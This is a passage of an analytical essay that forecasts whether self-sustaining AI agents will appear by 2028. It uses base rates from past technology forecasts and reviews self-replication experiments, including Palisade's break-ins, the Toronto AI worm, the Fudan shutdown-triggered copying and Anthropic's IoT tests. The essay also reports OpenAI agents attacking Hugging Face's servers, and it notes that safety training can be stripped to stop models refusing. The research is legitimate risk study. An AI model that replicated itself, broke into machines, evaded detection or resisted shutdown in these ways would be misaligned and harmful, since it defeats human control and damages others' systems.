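- Developers have no incentive to give up control. Qu and colleagues reply that greater independence protects an agent from account suspensions and rule changes on any one platform, which could raise its long-term returns. Some people would also release agents as experiments, as others did with Bitcoin and the free-software project GNU.
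- Cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent such agents. The reply is that agents can spread across providers and countries and pay from their own wallets, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence".
- Regulation and legal liability will deter people. Here the reply is that an agent may keep running after its owner has gone, and that anonymous or malicious people may ignore the law.
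- Rare agents won't matter. The reply is that early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains looked marginal too, and had lasting effects.

The replies are effective against the view that self-sovereign agents are impossible, but much weaker against the view that such agents are unlikely by 2030. To answer the second view, Qu and colleagues would have to show how much each barrier lowers the chance of success, and they give no estimate. Their central claim is only that these agents are a "near-term possibility".

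Katja Grace (2022) suggests in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people treat any force that isn't zero as if it were arbitrarily strong. They see an economic incentive as irresistible, and a regulation that can't stop every dangerous project as worthless. Grace offers this only as a weak guess about how people reason about AI risk, but it is a good description of the step from "control can't rule this out" to "control can't prevent this".

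The contrast between prevalence and existence is also overstated, because controls can affect whether any self-sustaining agent ever exists by lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds. If they cut that chance from 0.1% to 0.001%, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts falls from 63% to 1%. It would take 100,000 attempts to bring it back to 63%. Controls have no effect on existence only if the number of attempts is unlimited or somebody finds a way around them completely.

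Another part of the same paper weakens the reply about incentives. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent's copies. Each copy could keep its own wallet, all of them could share one that the developer can access, or each could keep a private wallet and pay a kind of tax to the developer. They expect the shared and taxed versions to come first because those benefit developers. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies by withdrawing the money. The profit motive would therefore lead first to agents in which the developer still has a financial interest and, if the wallet is shared, some control.

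An agent may have no accountable owner after its release, but somebody has to release it, and the law can deter that person beforehand. How strong the deterrent is depends on the chance of getting caught. The reply about rarity relies on well-known successes, but the comparison would also have to include malware and blockchains that vanished without a trace.

### Is the rest only procurement?

The South African technology site ITWeb argues that the remaining gap to a self-sovereign agent is "four procurement decisions" rather than a research problem. Such an agent has to earn revenue, hold funds in a wallet it controls, buy its own computing power and replicate, and ITWeb says an organisation can buy each of these capabilities today. Google and Coinbase have published systems for payments by machines, cloud companies sell computing power, and agents have already made money online.

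This is a good argument that nobody needs a scientific breakthrough. A company can buy its agent a wallet, a server and the software to start copies, but the agent will have an income only if customers keep deciding that its work is worth paying for.

Qu and colleagues, whose paper ITWeb relies on, list this among the unsolved problems. On a range of benchmark tasks, agents can produce work worth more than it costs to run them. But most of those benchmarks test one isolated task at a time, and a self-sustaining agent would have to work continuously across several services. Websites might ban it for being automated, and hostile users could trick it into sending them its money.

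For an agent to become self-sustaining, somebody would have to make all four procurement decisions for it and then give up the power to reverse them. ITWeb advises company boards to find out which of their agents can initiate payments and on whose authority, which assumes that companies can still refuse.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrate how separate these abilities are. About 1,200 agents found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. When Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, they turned back to OpenAI's systems and continued until OpenAI began shutting them down on July 19. But ITWeb reports that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. OpenAI had switched off its production protections for the test. It has since found that its standard software and instructions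 make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely.

Theft is the only route that doesn't require procurement. The July agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers without paying for them, and an agent that could support itself entirely on stolen machines would not need customers. It would count as self-sustaining even though it would not meet ITWeb's conditions.

### Technologies that people could have pursued

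Important exceptions would disprove the claim that feasible and valuable technologies always appear. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects apparent exceptions, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these cases.

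Geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments, and without that research supporters can't show that it is safe. Italy banned nuclear power altogether, while safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value at stake in that pandemic alone at $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. The first such trial for COVID-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

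Grace adds human cloning, genetic modification of people, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

AI Impacts has doubts about its own cases, mainly because it is unclear who had an incentive to go ahead. A technology worth trillions to the world can be worth very little to the people who could build it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, would have gone to the public as cleaner air, and Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month or two earlier. This matters less for self-sustaining agents, because an attempt may cost so little that someone could make one just out of curiosity.

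The table compares the cases with an agent on a rented server.

| Technology | What somebody needs | Would others notice early? | What if one actor ignores the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Billions of dollars a year | Yes | A large country could affect the whole planet |
| Nuclear power | A power plant | Yes, during construction | One more plant |
| Challenge trials | Volunteers, and regulators who accept the results | Probably | The company may be unable to sell the vaccine |
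| Genetic modification of people | A laboratory and willing parents | Not necessarily | A few modified children |
| Self-sustaining agent | Access to a model and a server | Not necessarily | One agent, which might copy itself |

The cases with large budgets and visible equipment are poor guides to cheap software. Writing about AI in general, AI Impacts similarly argues that the lessons of nuclear power apply better if powerful AI needs large, easily tracked facilities than if people can build it from common materials. It also warns that even regulation as successful as nuclear regulation may be inadequate if a single system can do global harm.

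When countries stopped building nuclear plants, engineers also lost the practice that would have made later plants cheaper and safer. A ban on self-sustaining agents would do little to prevent this kind of learning, because companies would keep improving ordinary agents, and most of those improvements would carry over to self-sustaining ones.

Restraint can also end suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

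For cheap software, the more relevant precedent may be a technology that was delayed even though nobody opposed it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Nobody had banned penicillin, and bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the start of that period. A similar 11-year delay would make every "by 2030" forecast of a self-sustaining agent wrong, even if the agent eventually appeared.

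Genetic modification is probably the closest match of these cases. Somebody in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, so it would have been wrong to forecast that nobody ever would. The person went to prison, and the practice has remained very rare. The rules did not prevent the first case, but they greatly reduced the number that followed. Self-sustaining agents might follow the same pattern, except that punishing whoever released an agent would not switch it off.

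## Choosing base rates from past technology forecasts

Penicillin, nuclear power and gene-edited babies are all plausible precedents for a self-sustaining agent, but they suggest different forecasts. A forecaster who starts from past cases therefore has to choose a reference class, the set of cases that count as precedents. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class.

The choice of base rate can decide the forecast. Suppose the question is whether at least one self-sustaining agent will exist by the end of 2028. Such an agent can be accurately described in three ways, and each leads to a different figure. First, it would be a piece of information technology, and *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports an average score of 87% for old forecasts about military information technology. Second, it is the subject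 of dated predictions, and the same paper cites a success rate of about 38% for short-range predictions from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Third, it is something nobody has confirmed in any year since AI research became a field in 1956, and a simple rule for events that have never happened converts that record into a chance of about 3%.

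A reference class should match the forecast on whatever affects the outcome. First appearances of past technologies suit a forecast that self-sustaining agents will exist, while technologies that spread are a better match for a forecast that such agents will become common. Computer worms and botnets are more useful for judging whether an agent would survive attempts to remove it than whether it could cover its costs. A narrow class usually matches better but has few members, and a rate based on two or three cases is unreliable.

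A forecaster also has to choose cases for the reference class without regard to how they turned out. Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple inventions fails this test, since it contains only successes.

### Old forecasts and how people scored them

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45% were accurate by this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The experts rated the business use of computers among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computers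 and communications were right, but less than about half in other fields were.

Kahn and Wiener had picked these innovations as likely, so the 45% rate applies to ideas that respected forecasters favoured and would be too high for ideas in general. They also wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign of huge overconfidence.

Kott and Perconti, who ran research for the US Army, collected 81 statements about what military technology would be like in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, mostly scoring a statement either 0 or 1. A technology scored 1 if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87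 for the 38 statements about information and 0.65 for the 43 about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles.

Kott and Perconti's selection of statements could have raised or lowered the score. They dropped statements that were too vague to check, which favours careful writers. But they also deleted caveats, so a forecast that a technology was possible if research went well became a forecast that it would be available. They did not try to count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

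Fye and colleagues' paper is linked to a larger project for the US Defense Department. Researchers verified 310 forecasts in the project's first round, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In an extension, they took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 precise enough to assess and verified 1,055. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti give the success rates as 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, even though longer horizons have wider windows.

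Accuracy scores for individual futurists depend heavily on who selects the futurists. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted people who were not famous for having guessed right, and picked the "Big Three" science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research then scored predictions from their non-fiction. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, 44% of Asimov's, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's were correct. For predictions purely about what technology could do, the figures were 73%, 51% and 41%. Karnofsky had an interest in the result because he had argued that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously.

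The programmer Dan Luu scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and got much lower figures: 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku. Fame is a poor guide to accuracy because, as Luu points out, someone can make 500 predictions and build a reputation on the 20 that came true. For contrast, Luu added people with better records, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50%, but chose them from memory, which introduces another bias.

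Estimates of the same futurist's accuracy can differ widely. Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, but Luu found 7% when checking the list that a supporter cited for that claim. Karnofsky describes a separate project that assessed predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were about equally split between true and false, but false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

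Vague wording explains some of these gaps. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without any standard for "reliable". If scorers keep such forecasts, the result depends partly on how generously they judge them. Arb marked 69 of its 458 long-range predictions by the three writers as ambiguous or near misses. The combined hit rate is 44% if these are left out, 37% if they all count as wrong, and 52% if they all count as right. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb generally used the writer's average forecast horizon.

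Easy predictions also distort the rates. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that things like time travel would not happen. Muehlhauser notes that hardly any of these exercises include a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so nobody can tell how difficult the forecasts were. Muehlhauser also commissioned Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a follow-up covering at least 400 long-range forecasts, and found it hard to learn from as well.

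Karnofsky's rough summary is that people often get 40–50% of interesting predictions right. That range is a reasonable starting base rate for a seriously predicted technology, though the rate for software is probably higher.

### Whether a technology arrives, and when

Much of the gap between Fye and colleagues' 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% may come from the scoring. Kott and Perconti asked whether a tested system existed by 2020, so one that had arrived in 2005 counted. Fye and colleagues asked whether an event happened near its predicted year, so a technology that came much too early or too late was a miss. Using 14% as the chance that a technology ever arrives would therefore be too pessimistic, and using 76% as the chance that it arrives on schedule would be too optimistic.

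Even the 76% depends on what counts as a hit. It rises to 81% if every statement that was at least half right counts, and to 89% if pointing to a promising line of research is enough. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, therefore give the figure as 76% "or better".

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in cost or performance, were best at predicting when. The predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late. If the same is true of self-sustaining agents, and 80% of comparable technologies eventually arrive, the chance of having such an agent by the predicted date would be 40%, because half of the arrivals would come later.

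Bold forecasters tend to predict changes too early. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu reports that by 2016 Kurzweil expected this by 2029, 18 years later than he had first predicted.

### From a demonstration to unattended use

A technology can arrive by one definition years before it arrives by another. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived once a system had passed its tests. They did not require success on real missions, because the chance to fly or fight them depends on whether there is a war. Major American weapons programmes take about two decades to go from concept to first operational use, and the underlying science can take another ten years or more.

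New Space Economy recommends making separate forecasts for technical feasibility, a prototype, operational deployment, commercial adoption and large-scale economic effects. A forecast about laser communications, for instance, may be right about the demonstration and wrong about mass adoption.

Whether someone is available to step in also matters for self-sustaining agents. In a demonstration, somebody can restart a crashed program, top up an account or run the whole test again. An unattended agent may not survive its first serious failure. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each day, its chance of surviving 90 days is only about 40%. Driverless cars won a desert race in 2005, but took about 15 more years to start carrying the public with nobody at the wheel.

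The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robots and AI in 2018 and has scored them every year since. *The Overestimate*, published by thesythesis.ai, reports that the forecasts were meant to be pessimistic but had proved too optimistic by January 2026. It attributes this to the assumption that society will rebuild its infrastructure as fast as technology improves. An agent on a rented server needs no new roads or factories, so its delay could be much shorter, though it would still have to deal with banks, marketplaces and identity checks designed for people.

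### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts. The superforecasters put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

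The institute scored that question together with three about AI benchmarks. The superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The four mistakes are not independent, because they all stem from the rapid improvement of language models. All four questions were also about test performance, which is easier to achieve than steady work in the outside world.

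Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, the researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. Their forecast had barely changed six years later, when the 2022 survey put the date at 2060, but the 2023 survey brought it forward 13 years to 2047.

The 2016 survey also covered narrower tasks. Researchers expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In 2025 the AI model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, for which the top student had scored 90. The same researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could by then.

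The dates given in forecasts about self-replication itself are only starting to arrive. In 2024, Amodei suggested that models might survive in the wild sometime between 2025 and 2028. As of the end of 2026, nobody has confirmed an agent that supports itself.

A self-sustaining agent needs skills in which forecasters have underestimated progress, such as writing code. It also has to keep earning an income and keep an account open for months, which is closer to the deployments that Brooks expected too soon. The record of AI forecasts is therefore a good reason to expect capable agents early, but a weaker reason to expect self-sustaining ones early.

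### An event that has never happened

With no confirmed self-sustaining agent, the simplest base rate is zero successes in however many years people have had to build one. Zero is a bad forecast because it would rule out every first. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this by assuming that, before any trials, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years without the event, Laplace's rule of succession gives:

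chance in the next year = 1 / (n + 2)

chance within the next k years = k / (n + k + 1)

The answer depends on when the counting starts. If it starts in 1956, there will have been 71 years without a success by the end of 2026, and the chance of a self-sustaining agent by the end of 2028 is 2 / (71 + 2 + 1), or 2.7%. If it starts in 2023, when METR published its tests of agents built on GPT-4, there will have been four such years, and the chance is 2 / (4 + 2 + 1), or 29%.

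If the count starts in 1956, most of the 71 years were not real trials, because there was no internet on which an agent could sell its work or rent a server. Starting in 2023 avoids this problem but makes the result depend heavily on Laplace's initial assumption, which puts the chance of success in the first year at one half. At the start of 2023, the rule would have given an 80% chance of an agent by the end of 2026. Counting in months instead of years would have raised that to 98%.

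Tom Davidson, in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), replaced the one half with a number that the forecaster has to justify. The forecaster chooses a start date, decides what counts as a trial and estimates p, the chance that the first trial succeeds, from loosely similar cases. After n failures:

chance within the next k trials = k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

Setting p to one half gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson was forecasting AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. With a start in 1956 and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the formula gave about a 4% chance of such AI by 2036. Davidson's central estimate, which also allowed for growth in research and computing power, was about 8%.

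Here is the same formula for self-sustaining agents, assuming that none appears before 2027. The first-year chances are only illustrations.

| First-year chance | By end of 2028, counting from 2023 | By end of 2028, counting from 1956 | By end of 2036, counting from 2023 | By end of 2036, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 29% | 2.7% | 67% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 13% | 2.4% | 43% | 11% |
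| 1 in 50 | 3.6% | 1.6% | 16% | 8% |

The first-year chance makes little difference after 71 failures, but after four failures it changes the answer for 2028 by a factor of eight. A forecaster who prefers the recent start date therefore has to justify the first-year chance as well.

Effort may also be a better unit than calendar years. If attempts double every year from 2023, the first four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of effort, and the next two contain 16 + 32 = 48. With a 1 in 10 chance for the first unit, the chance of success by the end of 2028 is 67%, compared with 13% when counting calendar years. This calculation treats every extra attempt as a separate trial, so 67% is too high if the attempts share an obstacle.

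### Mixing several classes

A forecaster who finds several classes reasonable can average them instead of choosing one. The forecaster converts every class to the same event and deadline, and weights each by how well it matches before seeing its probability. Classes that rely on the same cases should share one weight. The estimate is the sum of each probability multiplied by its weight. If a class implied that success was likely by now and there has been none, its weight should fall. Davidson also makes this adjustment.

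For example, suppose the two start dates with a first-year chance of 1 in 10 had equal weight at the beginning of 2023. The chance of no agent appearing in the next four years was 69% counting from 2023 and 95% counting from 1956. Multiplying each weight by its matching chance, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives weights of 42% for the 2023 start and 58% for the 1956 start. The mixed estimate for the end of 2028 is 0.42 × 13% + 0.58 × 2.4%, or about 7%.

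A forecaster could add short-range technology predictions as a third class, with a quarter of the total weight and a success rate of 38%. The match is rough, because under Fye and colleagues' window a two-year forecast would count as correct if the event came seven months late but not if it came very early. Adding this class doubles the estimate to about 15%, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the new class. When one class has a much higher success rate than the others, the forecaster should check it most carefully and report the estimate with and without it, here as 7–15%.

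## Weighing laboratory demonstrations of self-replication

The estimate of 7–15% by the end of 2028 does not account for what AI agents can now do. Several groups have measured this by telling agents to copy themselves, or to install a working model, on computers the researchers controlled. The best agents failed almost every such task in 2023, but in 2026 one spread through a simulated company network for a week. How much these results should change a forecast depends partly on how much of the work the researchers did for the agents.

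### Testing one skill at a time

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping the copy running. In each task, the agent is told to do one thing in a simplified setting, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing a financial service's identity checks.

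*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But an agent gets credit if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so one that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts would pass about half the time. One success in ten may be enough for an agent that can retry without penalty, but an agent that loses its account after the first failure needs to be much more reliable.

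As of late October 2026, AISI's latest published RepliBench figures were in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. These figures leave out more than a year of later progress.

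Separate scores for each part also don't measure how often an agent could complete all of them in order. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four parts would complete the whole sequence 13% of the time. The figure would be higher if an agent that completed one part usually completed the others, and lower if it also had to stay unnoticed. AISI thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

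### Copying onto a machine that is already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process, but without any obstacles. Their first study, described in BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, used one model from Meta and one from Alibaba. The researchers told each model to copy itself and gave it a scaffold with tools for operating the computer. In one version, the agent had to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down. In another, it had to pass the instruction on so that the copy would make further copies.

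Over ten trials, the Meta model produced a working copy in 50% of cases and the Alibaba model in 90%. Both models dealt with missing files and conflicting software without help. The researchers then tested 32 AI systems, and 11 copied themselves. This result counts systems, so it doesn't give the success rate per attempt. Air and colleagues report that one of the systems, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, succeeded in 70% of its trials.

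The agents in these tests already had the model weights and suitable hardware, so they did not have to buy, rent or break into anything. Under those conditions, copying a model mostly means moving files and starting a program, which is routine work for a system administrator. The studies are good evidence that agents could handle a long technical job by early 2025, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could get hold of a computer.

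### Breaking in first

Palisade Research added a break-in by prompting its agent to get into a named server, find login details and install a working model and scaffold there. The researchers supplied the server's address, ordinary software tools and a target with enough computing power to run the model. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and the login details were stored in the application the agent was attacking. For the Qwen models, a second agent handled the installation so that the first would not run out of working memory.

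The best-known result is the rise from 6% to 81% between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out nine months apart. Palisade recorded how far each run got:

| Model | Release | Took full control of the target | Got the model files onto it | Left a working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 37 | 32 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
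| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |

The oldest model already broke in every time, so all the improvement was in the later steps of moving the files and getting the model to run. This is strong evidence of rapid progress at installing models. It can't show whether agents also got better at breaking into well-defended machines, because the targets were weak.

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Including refusals only lowers Claude Opus 4.6 from 81% to about 72%, but it lowers GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%, because GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The higher figures are the relevant ones for forecasting a deliberate release, since somebody who plans to release an agent would either choose a model that doesn't refuse or remove a model's safety training.

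Claude and GPT installed Qwen's weights rather than their own, so the Qwen models' results are more relevant to weight replicators. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 9 of the 47 runs it didn't refuse (19%). The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48 (33%), on a single processor that rents for $1–2 an hour.

The smaller model also completed a chain. After one prompt on a machine in Canada, it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human instruction. One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. If every step had the same 33% chance of success as the first, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the agent could reach the next target under the same name. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find its own targets, and Air and colleagues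 think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors is probably the main bottleneck.

In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who estimated the size of the file transfer, compared the test environments to "soft jelly." O'Reilly still saw value in the research but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* similarly said that a full language model is far harder to move than a small worm.

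Air and colleagues answer part of this objection. Companies that run AI models often move large files between powerful servers, so one more transfer might not stand out. Each copy also took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. O'Reilly is probably right about ordinary office networks, but they rarely have the processors that a large model needs. A weight replicator's traffic would look most normal in the places where it could run. The ten-day figure is less convincing because it covers intrusions in general, few of which involve moving 119 gigabytes at once.

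### A week on a simulated network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built the worm and left the search for targets to an AI agent. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they exploit stops it. This one used an AI model to examine each machine and work out how to attack it. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of chip that most AI models run on.

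The network contained 33 simulated servers, Windows computers and small devices, which the researchers had given common weaknesses found in real company networks. They also designed the scaffold to supply technical knowledge that a small model lacks. Guan and colleagues think earlier tests underrated small models because the models were short of information rather than unable to reason.

In 15 seven-day runs without human help, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. An old model may therefore remain dangerous even as companies fix the flaws it learned about in training.

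The worm reached 62% of the network in a week, but only about 37% of its individual attacks succeeded, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. It found a weakness about 80% of the time, took control in 53% of those cases and then installed a working copy in 88% of the cases where it had control. These rates multiply to about 37%. The worm could retry after a failure, and if every attempt on a machine had an independent 37% chance, it would succeed on 60% of machines within two attempts and 90% within five. Reaching only 62% suggests that it ran short of time or that its attacks on some machines kept failing. In the second case, more attempts would help little.

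The 62% figure is for copies of the agent, not the model, which could run only on captured machines with a GPU. Agents on weaker devices sent their queries to one of those machines, so they resembled scaffold replicators with a stolen model provider.

Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining threats driven by AI "are no longer theoretical". Their worm came closer to being a self-sustaining agent than anything in the other experiments because it ran on hijacked computers. But these computers were simulated on equipment that the researchers owned and paid for. The researchers had also placed a weakness on every machine, which may not be true of real networks. However, they deliberately gave the worm no ability to hide, a limit that a criminal would have no reason to impose.

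### Television boxes and small models

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports several experiments by Anthropic's researchers that are easy to confuse. For example, TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists self-replication among the things that small models can already do, but the small models failed to complete the replication sequence in the tests.

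*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers connected 15 off-brand Android television boxes and divided a model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so 750 words would take around 43 minutes, and an agent may write that much before taking a single action. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total, which makes the hardware for a slow agent very cheap. However, people had assembled the network, and no agent had spread across it.

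Another experiment tested whether a small model could set up a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion weights, succeeded on 8 of 9 types, including Macs and a gaming graphics card. This adaptability is an advantage over traditional malware, whose developers have to adapt it to each kind of device in advance.

A separate test covered the full sequence on eight emulated Android devices (software imitations of real ones) behind a firewall. The agent had to find a device, gain access, install a model, start it and repeat the process. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* notes that it was the only model with published weights to complete the test. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about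 38% and 96%.

Breaking in was trivial because the researchers had left the devices without a login, and they describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Michael Bailey, one of the outside experts in Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), objects to both the easy break-in and the use of an emulated network.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It is far too large for a television box, so it stayed on its own server and put a small Llama model on the devices, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an account on a partisan site. Unlike GLM-5.2, the models small enough to run on the devices could not reliably spread. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", though they project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

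The small models made their mistakes when combining steps, and small differences in reliability matter a great deal in a long sequence. Suppose each of the eight devices takes four steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the run. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish all 32 steps in only 3% of runs. To finish 80% of runs, as GLM-5.2 did, it would need to get each step right 99.3% of the time. A small model could therefore fail the full test for a long time and then start passing after a fairly modest improvement, so its failure today is weak evidence that success is far away.

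Saxton tried a much smaller model of one billion weights on the cheap computer that controls his lights. The model followed his rules but also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list and did not exist. One evening's test of one model proves very little about models 9 or 26 times as large, but inventing a device is the sort of mistake that would end a replication attempt.

Even a successful small replicator might spread slowly and be noticeable. Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers to take days to double. TechRadar reports that it would leave network traces, such as multi-gigabyte files arriving on newly infected devices, and that it would have to spread more slowly to hide better. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), calls the finding "necessarily tempered" by the difficulties the experiment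 revealed.

### Who did each part of the work

A percentage means little without a list of the jobs the agent did not have to do. RepliBench is not in this table because it tests the jobs separately.

| Job | Fudan | Palisade | Toronto | Anthropic's network test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to replicate | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Find the next machine | Not needed | Researchers | Agent | Agent |
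| Get in | Not needed | Agent, through one simple weakness | Agent, through weaknesses the researchers had planted | Agent, with no login in the way |
| Install a working model | Agent, its own | Agent, its own for Qwen and Qwen's for Claude and GPT | Agent, its own, on machines with a GPU | Agent, a different and smaller one |
| Pay for the computers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

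It would be wrong to combine the best results from each column into one capable agent, because they come from different systems, as the third and fourth rows show. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in Palisade's test, but it has no access to its own weights. The Toronto worm had its own model, but its success rate for a single attack was less than half of Claude's, though it was tested on a more varied set of machines. A forecaster needs evidence that one system can do all the jobs in the same run.

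The experiments also lacked some help that a determined attacker could supply. Palisade used general-purpose scaffolds and did not train any model for the task. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use in a test changes how capable it appears. Stronger models have come out since most of these experiments, and in AISI's tests of hacking ability, the leading models with published weights, including GLM-5.2, were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The success rates are therefore too high for well-defended targets, but may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve against weakly defended ones.

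### Whether the result was expected anyway

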